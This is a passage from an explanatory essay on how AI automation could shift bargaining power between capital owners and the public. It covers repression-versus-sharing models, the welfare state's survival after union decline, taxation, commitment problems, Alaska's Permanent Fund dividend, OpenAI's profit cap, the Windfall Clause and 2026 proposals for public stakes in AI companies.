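| 60% | 1.5 to 2.0 | 62% |
| 40% | None | 43% |
| 5% | None | 10% |

These figures use the same χ of 5% and describe a fully automated economy. At lower levels of automation, owners tolerate higher taxes, because repression would take a larger share of their income.

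Even so, the model seems to predict too many coups. If repression costs 5% of output and owners receive 40% of national income, they should prefer a coup to any tax above about 17%. Many rich democracies collect more than a third of national income in tax, and their owners have not overthrown them. Some of that money pays for roads and courts that owners use too, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The model leaves out something that protects these democracies, perhaps that owners cannot organize a coup or do not want one.

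### Would owners act together?

The model's government acts for all owners at once. Real owners may disagree, as the makers of basic goods and luxuries did in Saint-Paul's model of a basic income. Each may also want the others to pay for the police. A faction losing to its rivals could offer the public votes or money in return for support.

But owners don't necessarily share their wealth when they are divided. Without a government to coordinate them, the owners in the model keep automating even as the risk of revolt rises. Workers might then get neither public services nor peace.

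The people may not be united either, and a little sharing can make repression easier if it persuades some of the opposition not to take part in a revolt. In the model, a government never combines sharing with repression, because repression alone brings the risk down to χ. But Norway's elites did both, making concessions that strengthened the moderates in the labor movement while repressing the radicals. Brazil also did both in response to land protests in the 1990s, according to historical work that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

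### Would owners have scruples?

The owners in the model care only about their expected income. In List's experiment with earned money, about two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, and many owners might likewise refuse to live off repression. Such scruples would have the same effect as a higher R. Suppose repression costs owners 40% of output in money, and they would give up another 40% to avoid being responsible for it. They would then choose as if it cost 80%, and sharing could last for values of β up to 3.9.

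Scruples would have to be very strong to matter that much. They would matter more if sharing were cheap, which depends on what rebels want. The model assumes that the reward for revolt grows in step with the owners' income, so the cost of keeping people content grows too. But people might revolt only when they can't live decently.

Suppose giving the population an income of 20 is enough to prevent any revolt, while policing them costs 5 but leaves a 5% risk that the owners lose everything. If output is 100, owners keep 80 by sharing and can expect about 90 from repression. If output is 1,000, they keep 980 by sharing and can expect about 945 from repression. Sharing becomes the better choice for owners once output passes about 305, so getting richer favors sharing, the reverse of the model's result.

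Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite links the English farm riots of 1830 to threshing machines, and finds that people who lose out from new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. This supports the view that automation can cause unrest, but leaves open whether people with secure, comfortable lives would rebel because the owners had a thousand times more.

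### What if AI weakens the threat itself?

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI could make repression cheaper, for example through surveillance, and that this would strengthen their conclusion. They assume that the cost of repression grows with output, which may already overstate the cost for a rich country. Policing the same number of people shouldn't cost ten times as much just because machines produce ten times as much. But repression also needs forces willing to carry it out, and soldiers have sometimes refused.

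In the model, automation never makes a revolt harder. It gives people more reason to join, and the fraction of people who must join for the revolt to succeed doesn't depend on how many machines the owners have. But if robots guarded the power stations and kept the factories running, a revolt might fail even if everyone joined.

Owners could then do without sharing or large-scale repression. In a fully automated economy with a β of 0.3, they would pay a 10% tax to keep the peace. If a revolt could not succeed, they would pay nothing, and people would again depend on the owners' generosity.

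## Has the welfare state outlasted the power that built it?

The share of employees in unions in rich countries has halved since 1985, yet governments still spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and benefits. If people's shares of wealth simply depended on their bargaining power, much of that spending should have ended when unions weakened. This is the strongest historical evidence that institutions can keep paying people after the power that supported them has declined. The evidence is limited, though, because some groups had deep cuts that the totals don't show, and because employers and governments needed workers throughout.

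### How workers won it

*Power resource theory* explains the size of a country's welfare state by how well its workers organized. The sociologists Walter Korpi, Gøsta Esping-Andersen and others developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. Owners have capital, while most workers have only their labor to sell, and an employer can usually replace any one of them. But workers far outnumber owners. They can use their numbers to gain power at work through unions and in parliament through labor parties, because a poor person's vote counts as much as a rich person's. The theory therefore predicts generous benefits in countries like Sweden, with strong unions and a labor party that was often in government, and meager ones in the United States.

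In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), Esping-Andersen judged welfare states by how well people could live without selling their labor. Workers who can afford to be ill or unemployed depend less on their employer, so each gain they win should make the next one easier. The Austrian reforms offer little evidence of this for individual pay, since higher unemployment benefits barely raised wages.

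Fear of revolt also helped to start some of these programs. On either account, the programs should shrink once workers lose their power.

### Fewer members, more spending

The union figures below come from the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. The spending figures come from its *Social Expenditure (SOCX) Update 2023* (2023) and, for 2024, its *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025).

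| OECD average | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who belong to a union | 30% (1985) | 15% (2023/24) |
| Employees covered by a collective agreement | 47% (1985) | 33.6% (2023/24) |
| Public social spending as a share of GDP | 17.7% (2007) | 21.0% (2024) |

Most of the growth in social spending came before 2000. In the 17 countries with records going back to 1960, average spending rose from 7.9% of GDP to 17.9% over those four decades, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Since then it has jumped in crises and fallen back only part of the way. The financial crisis raised the average to 20.6% in 2009, and after ten years of economic growth it was still 19.8%.

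These averages aren't perfectly comparable, because the spending figure counts Iceland as much as the United States, while the union figure gives more weight to countries with more employees. The United States therefore pulls the union figure down a lot. Membership is also a rough guide to union power, because in some countries unions and employers' associations sign agreements for whole industries, which cover people who never joined. France has few union members and spends 30.6% of GDP on social programs, while Iceland, where about 90% of workers belong to a union, spends 19.2%.

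Union membership has also held up best in the public sector, which runs the welfare state. Across 28 OECD countries, 41.3% of public employees were union members in 2024, compared with 10.1% of private employees. In the United States, the private-sector figure was 5.9%, a record low, according to CEPR, a Washington research center. Public school teachers and nurses in public jobs have their own reasons to defend public spending, and they can still strike.

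### Why cuts are hard

The political scientist Paul Pierson gave the best-known explanation for this survival in his 1994 book on Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, and in a 1996 article, *The New Politics of the Welfare State*. Both leaders wanted to cut social programs and faced weakened unions, but most of the large programs survived. Pierson argued that the programs had created their own defenders. Someone has to organize people to demand public pensions, but once a country has them, millions of pensioners know exactly what they would lose if the pensions were cut.

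If a welfare cut takes $1,000 a year from each of 100,000 people and returns the money to ten million taxpayers, each taxpayer gains $10 a year. The losers will remember the cut at the next election and most of the winners won't notice it, so a politician can lose votes by making it even though the winners outnumber the losers a hundred to one. Governments that want to save money therefore try to avoid blame. They make cuts that are gradual or hard to understand, or they wait for a crisis and get the other parties to share responsibility.

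In 1980 Thatcher's government quietly cut Britain's basic state pension by tying it to prices alone instead of raising it in line with earnings. No pensioner's check got smaller, but over about twenty years the pension fell from roughly a quarter of average earnings to a sixth. A later government promised to raise it at least as fast as earnings from 2011.

### What the totals hide

A country can spend more on a program while each person gets less from it. If 20 pensioners each receive 5 in a country with an income of 1,000, pensions cost 10% of income. If the number of pensioners rises to 30 and each pension falls to 4, pensions cost 12% of the same income. Higher unemployment also raises spending by adding claimants. Esping-Andersen similarly warned against judging welfare states by their spending, because workers had fought for protection and spending was only a rough sign of whether they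 got it.

Korpi and Joakim Palme (2003) compared what individuals received from sickness, work-injury and unemployment insurance in 18 rich countries between 1975 and 1995, using *replacement rates*, the fraction of a lost wage that a benefit replaces. They found large cuts in several countries, with Britain's among the deepest. Left-wing parties in government made major cuts less likely and conservative ones made them more likely, as power resource theory predicts. They also counted the return of mass unemployment as a loss in itself, since full employment had been part of what workers won. *West European welfare states* likewise disputes Pierson's claim that theories of how welfare states grew can't explain how governments cut them.

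Jacob Hacker (2004) pointed out that protection can shrink even when no program is cut, which he called *drift*. American employers offered less secure health insurance and pensions, and Congress did not update public programs to fill the gap, so families carried more of the risk. Opponents can weaken a program this way by blocking updates to it, which is much easier than repealing it.

Drift could be very fast in an AI boom. Suppose a pension is worth 25% of average income and rises only with prices. If real income grows by 2% a year, the pension falls to about 17% of average income after 20 years. At 20% growth, a rate that some forecasters expect from advanced AI, it falls to 17% in just over two years and to 4% after ten. Pensioners could still buy everything they bought before, unless richer people bid up the price of housing, but their pensions would have fallen far behind average income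 without anyone voting for that.

### Who kept their benefits

Retired people are the best counterexample to the idea that only useful people get a share. Most do no paid work and couldn't go on strike. Yet pensions averaged 7.7% of GDP across the OECD in 2019, nearly two fifths of public social spending, compared with 0.6% of GDP for unemployment benefits. Pension spending rose from 6.7% of GDP in 2000 to 8.1% in 2024, according to OECD data reported by the news agency Lusa (2025), though much of that growth reflects aging populations.

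Pensioners do have leverage as voters, because a politician who offends enough voters loses office. AI can't make a vote less valuable by doing the voter's job. Older citizens also vote at higher rates than young ones. In the 2024 US election, about 75% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau.

American programs for people who vote less have fared worse. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with fixed grants to the states, and added work requirements and time limits. Congress has kept the basic grant at about $16.5 billion a year since then, so it has lost roughly half its value to inflation. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, calculates that for every 100 poor families with children, 68 received cash aid in 1996 and 21 did in 2020.

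The budget law of July 2025 treated the two groups differently. It gave people aged 65 and over an extra tax deduction of up to $6,000. It also cut federal spending on Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, by about $900 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. The deduction began immediately, but lawmakers set the deadline for Medicaid's new work requirements at January 2027, two months after the midterm elections, as one would expect from Pierson's account of blame avoidance.

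Voting strength doesn't explain everything. Congress passed the law by *budget reconciliation*, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Senate rules bar using that procedure to change Social Security pensions. Medicaid had also grown for decades although poor people vote relatively little. It pays hospitals and nursing homes, which lobby for it. Pierson had argued that programs for the poor often survived cuts better than programs that also served the middle class. The sociologist Jens Alber objected that asking whether conservative governments met their goals doesn't reveal how different groups of recipients fared.

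Pensioners also get public sympathy, because most of them once worked and paid into the system, and most younger voters expect to be old one day. This advantage may matter more for AI than their turnout. People who lost a job to AI after 30 years of work might get similar sympathy. But to a hostile politician, people who never had a job because AI was already doing the work would look more like the families who lost cash aid after 1996.

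### When wages stop paying the bills

Unions declined, but workers still earned wages, and taxes on those wages remained the main source of public money. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes supply 36% of revenue and individual income tax 49%, and about four fifths of the income tax falls on wages and retirement income. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* puts taxes on employment at 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain in 2024.

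Governments usually tax labor more heavily than capital, so tax revenue falls as a share of the economy when income shifts from workers to owners. The table uses assumed tax rates of 40% on wages and 20% on capital income.

| Output | Labor share | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 32 | 32% |
| 112 | 50% | 33.6 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 220 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 200 | 20% |

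In the second row the government has more money than before. But if voters want schools and hospitals to keep pace with the economy, these now cost 35.8, and the budget is 2.2 short.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimated how automation would affect public finances in the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of the tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. People would want 11.3% more public services, but existing tax rates would fund only 7.3% more. Meeting the full demand would raise the deficit by nearly one percentage point of output, almost entirely because of the shift toward lightly taxed capital.

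The result reverses if governments do not expand services at all, and the deficit falls by 1.5 points. But even without expansion, the deficit rises if foreign investors supply the extra machines and take the income abroad. Bastani and colleagues also found that governments could cover the gap by letting cash benefits rise only with prices or wages, both of which grow more slowly than output in their model. The budget would then balance through Hacker's drift, at the expense of people living on benefits.

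This is a mild case of automation, and modest tax increases are enough to sustain the welfare state. The last row of the table shows a more radical case, in which a 20% tax on owners raises 200, six times the original revenue. So a falling labor share needn't bankrupt the welfare state, but it does mean that the government must collect nearly all its money from owners, who may be few, well organized and able to move their profits abroad.

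### What to tax instead

Economists disagree about how to do this. Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes from labor to consumption, including AI services that people buy for themselves. They oppose taxes on robots or computing power for now, because these would discourage investment. They would also tax *rents*, profits beyond what it takes to make someone invest, such as those of a monopoly. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to the AI company Anthropic, which had no say in the article.)

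A consumption tax reaches owners only when they spend. If an owner earns 900 and spends 90, a 20% tax on consumption raises 18, while a 20% tax on income raises 180. Korinek and Lockwood recognize this problem and expect that governments might eventually have to tax AI systems' accumulation of resources directly, if AI firms came to reinvest almost everything they earned. Growiec and colleagues would target capital from the start, either by giving everyone a stake in it or by taxing it to fund a basic income.

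Taxing capital has costs too. Dorrell cites researchers at the International Monetary Fund who simulated a 15% tax on capital income in Britain and found that households lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised. That result is a reason to worry about slower investment, but it would be less persuasive if most people no longer had wages to lose.

*Position* favors taxing *tokens*, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) sets out the writer Dave Friedman's objections to a similar idea from the investor Mark Cuban. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work, and a tax on domestic companies would favor foreign ones. Token prices have also fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. At that rate, a tax of $1 per million tokens would rise from 10% of a $10 price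 to 2,000% of a 5-cent price in one year.

Some of the proposals still rely on taxing wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people who build AI grow rich while the workers it replaces earn less, so the government taxes the builders to compensate the others. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because the builders' pay grows faster than the compensation they fund. If displaced workers are to gain as much as everyone else, the rate has to keep rising. The tax works as long as AI needs human builders, but AI already writes much of its own code.

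Legislators have started with narrower measures. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia lawmakers approved what seems to be the first US tax linked directly to data centers' electricity use. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure paid for by technology firms, and others want the public to own part of the AI companies. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in the fact that a narrow majority in Congress can pass such taxes through budget reconciliation. The next narrow majority could repeal them the same way, and Congress has already used reconciliation to cut Medicaid.

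### Could votes be enough?

There is one good reason to expect voters to do better in an AI economy than the unemployed do now. The unemployed are usually a small minority whose benefits most voters help pay for. If AI took most people's jobs, people living on public money would be the majority, and a party that proposed to cut them all off could expect to lose. Owners' best hope would be to divide that majority, for instance by protecting pensioners while cutting benefits for everyone younger, or by paying only citizens who had once worked.

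The history can't show whether that majority would win if workers were no longer needed. The welfare state has so far survived the decline of unions, but during that decline companies kept hiring and governments kept relying on taxes on wages. Dorrell also worries that a government that drew most of its revenue from a few technology companies might listen to them more than to voters. Voters would still choose the government, but every party would have to keep those companies paying.

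The US midterms of November 2026 offer a little evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI and jobs. The news site Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favoring AI safety did well. The industry's money didn't decide these contests or the local votes on data centers. But Transformer also thought AI had swayed few votes outside some local races, and nobody was voting on how to divide AI profits. Most voters still lived on their own or a relative's wages. Any new tax will need President Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto.

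A convincing test would need a democracy where AI profits had replaced wages as the main source of both income and tax revenue, and no such country exists yet. If voters in one kept benefits rising as fast as output through several elections, despite the owners' opposition, that would show that votes can secure people a share of the wealth without the other kinds of leverage.

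## Can people secure a share before they lose their leverage?

Votes alone might not be enough, so people could use the leverage they still have to get something that keeps paying them after the leverage is gone. The obstacle is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise fails because the party that made it will later gain by breaking it and no one can stop them.

Suppose an owner and the people produce 100 this year, and output will be 100 again next year. The people can enforce a share of 40 this year, while the owner still needs them, but nothing next year, when AI will have replaced them. If the owner promises them 40 in each year, they can count on only the first 40, because nothing will make the owner pay the rest. To secure 80, they must take all of it this year, or take 40 now and an asset that will yield 40 next year and that the owner can't take back.

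Suppose an owner receives 100 a year and promises people 40 this year and 40 next year. An owner who means to keep that promise loses nothing by paying all 80 this year, because the owner still keeps 120 over the two years. Whether the owner agrees to pay early depends on what the people can threaten this year.

### Why cash may not be enough

Political scientists worked out this problem while trying to explain wars. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two states, one of which is growing stronger. Both would prefer a lasting compromise to a war, but the rising state can't guarantee that it won't demand more later. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can, not because it expects an invasion but because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

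Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and struggles over government policy, where one cause is "the inability of one Congress to bind another." A peaceful deal fails when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight.

AI could cause such a shift by making next year's output much larger than this year's. Suppose that a long strike this year would win the people a permanent 40% of output, but would cut output by a fifth in both years. If output without a strike would be 100 each year, the strike is worth 64 to the people, and the owner can pay them that much out of this year's 100 to prevent it.

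If next year's output will be 1,000, the strike would get the people 40% of the remaining 880, or 352. The owner has only 100 to hand over this year, and the people have no reason to believe a promise about next year. So they strike, and the owner is left with 528. A binding claim to 40% without a strike would have given the people 440 and the owner 660.

The owner could try to borrow against next year's output and pay the people in cash. But lenders would agree only if they trusted the courts to collect the debt, and in that case the people could probably rely on the courts too.

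Owners therefore have a selfish reason to give up an asset while people can still cause trouble. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, if this removes its rival's reason to attack. Nineteenth-century elites gained in a similar way by extending the vote.

The people also have to be careful about what they concede. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. A population that let an owner automate the police in return for yearly payments would be taking the risk Finland feared, since the owner could use the police to press for more.

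In these models, both sides foresee the shift in power. Real people may disagree about whether AI will replace them, and a strike to secure a share of wealth that doesn't exist yet would be hard to organize. If workers wait until everyone is convinced that AI will replace them, withholding their labor may no longer give them any leverage.

### What does the asset pay if the owner stops cooperating?

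An asset protects people only if it raises their disagreement payoff, so the test is what it would pay if the owner stopped cooperating. Suppose AI alone makes 990 of a possible 1,000 and the people can make 10 by themselves. If they own 30% of the AI's output and can enforce the claim, they get 297 from it and 10 from their own work, or 307 in all, and the owner gets 693. Cooperation still produces no joint gain, but the people get their 307 without one. If payment requires the owner's consent, they can count on only the 10 they make themselves.

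The next table ranks four ways of giving people that 30%, from the weakest to the strongest.

| What the people hold | What it pays if the owner stops cooperating | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly transfer, funded by a tax on the owner | Nothing, once lawmakers leave it out of a budget | Voters, at the next election |
| Non-voting shares | 30% of any dividend, which the board can set at zero | Courts |
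| Voting shares | The same, but the people can also vote on who runs the company | Courts, and the people's own votes |
| Computing capacity, with the models that run on it | Whatever the machines produce | The people who hold the machines, with help from the police |

An owner who controls the company can take money out of it before the other shareholders get any. Suppose the owner also owns the power plant and overcharges the AI company by 590 for electricity. The company's profit falls from 990 to 400, and the people's 30% share falls from 297 to 120. They could sue, but they would have to prove that the price was unfair.

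Votes help, though a holder of 30% loses to a holder of 70% on most questions. British law requires 75% of the votes to change a company's articles, its basic rules, so a holder of 30% can block changes to them. With 51%, the people could choose the board, and the owner would depend on that board for dividends.

Computing capacity comes last because, to deprive people of it, the owner would have to seize it or shut it off rather than just decline to pay. But it passes the test only if the people also have a copy of the AI model and their own supply of electricity. If the owner can cancel the software license, the people's chips would sit idle. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, so the people would have to keep spending part of their earnings on replacements.

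Drago and Laine favor a related approach in their essays in *The Intelligence Curse*. They want developers to build technology that lets ordinary people keep earning money and challenging those in power, because they distrust "any arrangement where you have no power." Owning machines could serve that purpose even if people's labor had lost its value.

The order in the table could depend on the country. Shares may be better than machines where courts are reliable, since most people don't know how to run a data center. But if the AI's owner controls the courts, the owner can decide what the shares are worth. If the owner also controls an automated police force, people can't count on keeping their machines either.

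### Alaska's oil dividend

In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other income from minerals into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The constitution doesn't protect the fund's investment income in this way. Since 1982, the state has used some of that income to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident.

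*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), the state supreme court's ruling on the Permanent Fund dividend, sets out the formula in state law. The formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, or roughly one average year's income. Half of that goes to the dividend, in equal payments.

In 2016 Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to $695.65 million, so residents got $1,022 each, about half what they had expected. Legislators could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but they didn't vote on an override.

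Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to make the dividend automatic, so that the governor could not veto it. The court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids lawmakers to reserve state revenue for a special purpose, because its drafters wanted each legislature and governor to control their own spending. The amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding" like other programs.

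This rule in Alaska's constitution follows the same principle that Powell described for Congress. The drafters had a good democratic reason for it, but it means that no Alaska legislature can promise a dividend that the next one has to pay.

| Year | Dividend | Year | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | 2023 | $1,312 |
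| 2018 | $1,600 | 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2020 | $992 | 2026 | $1,200 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The last figure comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) and includes a $200 energy payment. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation, according to *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Stone, 2025).

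The formula is still in state law, but the state hasn't followed it since 2015, the Juneau Empire (2025) reported. In 2026 it would have produced a dividend of about $3,650 and cost $2.4 billion. Sabbatini reported in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that lawmakers settled on $1,000 plus the energy payment. The dividend was 27% of the formula amount.

Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed paying the full amount, which would have used more than half of the state's main savings account. The version of the budget that reached the House floor included a dividend of about $3,800, but paying it depended on a supermajority vote to spend those savings. Three minority Republicans helped remove that dividend, according to KYUK's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). One of them said the state couldn't afford it.

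Few benefits seem to have better political protection than Alaska's dividend. About 84% of the population received it in 2024, so nearly every voter had a stake in it, and the state needed its people as much as ever. Alaska has paid the dividend every year since 1982, totaling more than $31 billion by 2024. Voters seem to have kept it alive, but they haven't been able to keep it at the level set by law.

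The rest of the money helped pay for schools and other services in a state with no personal income tax. The Juneau Empire described a Senate bill that would give a quarter of the yearly transfer from the fund to dividends, or about $1,420 each in 2025. The whole transfer was therefore worth nearly $5,700 per recipient. Alaskans got $1,000 of that in cash and the rest as public spending. Some may prefer this split, but the legislature chose it, and no resident could insist on the cash.

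The principal has done better. The constitution bars the governor and legislature from spending it without asking the voters, and the fund as a whole was worth more than $86 billion in September 2025, or about $116,000 per resident. But the constitution gives no individual a claim to the fund, so a resident can't sell that $116,000, borrow against it or take it to another state.

In April 2024 the Alaska House considered a constitutional amendment that would require the state to follow the dividend formula in state law, The Alaska Current (2024) reported. Lawmakers were still choosing the amount themselves in 2026. Even with the amendment, they could have cut the dividend by passing an ordinary law to change the formula, because the proposal didn't set an amount.

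### An income as a power to refuse

Alaska's dividend is far too small to live on. In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues for an income large enough to live on. In his view, people are free only if they have the power to refuse to work for others. People without property lack that power because others own all the land and resources they would need to survive. An unconditional income would restore that power.

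In the bargaining model, such an income can raise wages by making people less desperate to make a deal quickly. In the first example, the people's impatience left them with 27.5 of the 100 they produced with the owner. If a secure income made them as patient as the owner, they would get 45, on top of the income itself. If it didn't make them more patient, it wouldn't raise their wages, because they get it with or without a job and so it doesn't change what they gain by making a deal.

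That benefit disappears once AI can do the work. People can still refuse work, but refusing gives them no leverage when nobody needs their labor. The income is then valuable only as a means of living, and it matters even more who could take it away.

One objection to Widerquist's argument is that a state that pays the income can also stop it. Governor Walker halved Alaska's dividend with a veto. A person who depends on the state for food may be able to refuse any employer but still be afraid to offend the government.

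All property depends on the state, including the AI owner's, but people keep what they own when the government does nothing. Alaskans, by contrast, get no dividend unless their legislature acts. To take someone's house, officials would have to act visibly, and other homeowners would wonder whether they were next. A basic income would be harder to stop if it came from assets that people held in their own names, although a determined government could seize those too.

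### OpenAI's cap on profits

Companies have also made promises about AI wealth before it existed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a company that could raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Any returns above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

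OpenAI loosened this promise and then dropped it. The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would multiply it by ten in about 13 years. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and removed the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

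Whether the nonprofit lost by this depends on how much money AI makes. OpenAI never published all the investors' limits, but suppose they added up to $1 trillion. Leaving aside the right to extra shares, the two arrangements compare like this:

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
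| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

With these limits, the shares are worth more than the cap would have provided, up to a total of about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the cap would have been better, by $73 trillion in the last row. OpenAI removed the cap's protection for the case in which AI produces most of the world's wealth. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

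Bargaining theory suggests a less flattering explanation. OpenAI needed far more money than in 2019, and some new investors made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. The public, which was supposed to benefit from the cap, had nothing to withhold and no right to sue.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a stronger position, because they oversee charities in their states and could have gone to court. In December 2024, OpenAI was also planning to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan after talks with the two offices, and the Foundation still appoints the company's board.

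Owning 26% of the shares and controlling the board may be worth more than a cap that investors could negotiate away, if we judge assets by what they pay without cooperation. But these assets belong to the Foundation, whose directors choose whom to help within the limits of its charitable purpose. No member of the public can demand a payment.

### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed a more formal promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding agreement to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's output. They argued that American corporate law would let directors sign such an agreement. No leading AI company is known to have signed one.

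The idea depends on companies signing early, while success is uncertain and the promise is cheap. Suppose a company agrees to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, and world output is $100 trillion a year. If the company earned $5 trillion a year, it would owe $800 billion a year, or about $100 per person on Earth. If it sees a one in 1,000 chance of this, the expected cost of signing is $0.8 billion a year. At a one in ten chance, the expected cost is $80 billion a year. So companies become less willing to sign as the windfall becomes more likely, which is also when the public is most likely to start asking for a share.

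Collecting the money could be harder than getting the company to sign. Someone would need the right to sue a company whose profits were 5% of world output, and a court would need the power to make it pay. The company might also have moved its models and chips to a subsidiary that never signed. The clause would be stronger if the company put shares in an independent trust on the day it signed. The trustees would already hold the shares when the profits arrived, so to avoid sharing those profits the company would have to take the shares back instead of just failing to pay.

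## Would the public stakes in AI companies proposed in 2026 work?

In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders suggested giving Americans shares in AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for something similar. The proposed stakes ranged from 1% of one company to half of every large one. As of December, none of these proposals appears to have given the public any shares. A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $9 a year. Sanders's plan might pay $1,000, but Congress could decide not to spend the money that way.

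### What they proposed

OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" in an April policy paper. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would donate shares to the fund and citizens would receive the benefits. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same percentage to a fund modeled on Alaska's. OpenAI's rival Anthropic was reportedly not in such talks, according to Free Press Journal. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described OpenAI's talks as very preliminary, and no agreement appears to have followed.

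Trump had welcomed the general idea in June, telling reporters "It would be a beautiful thing," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He promised only to look into it, and didn't name a percentage or say who would hold the shares. The article also reported that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1–5%. Trump's administration has already taken stakes in other companies, including Intel.

Sanders published a full bill in June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a federal fund, which would own half the company. The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centers, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the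 fund would get half of the AI part.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed by the time that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto it. If it became law, shareholders would probably argue in court that the government was taking their property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

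"We don't need charity. We need ownership," Newsom said in a May speech quoted by NCEO, an organization that promotes employee ownership. He called this "universal basic capital," but the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which he signed two days later, doesn't use that phrase and creates no public stake. It orders studies instead. One covers severance pay, including payment in shares, for workers who lose their jobs. Another covers ways to direct part of AI companies' revenue to AI projects that benefit the public. The deadlines for both had passed by December. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with the results.

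Newsom also said that voters were demanding an ownership stake, and Trump predicted that one would make people like AI better. Neither remark shows how many voters want a stake, and poll results could depend heavily on the wording. For example, a pollster could accurately describe Sanders's bill as a plan to pay every American $1,000 a year from AI, or as a plan for the government to take half of the largest AI companies.

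### What would each person get?

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The table uses this figure and older valuations from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) of $965 billion for Anthropic and $1.8 trillion for SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets. It assumes that the fund pays out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders proposes, and divides the money among 340 million Americans.

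| What the public owns | Value of the stake | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $12.5 billion | $37 | $1.84 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9.19 |
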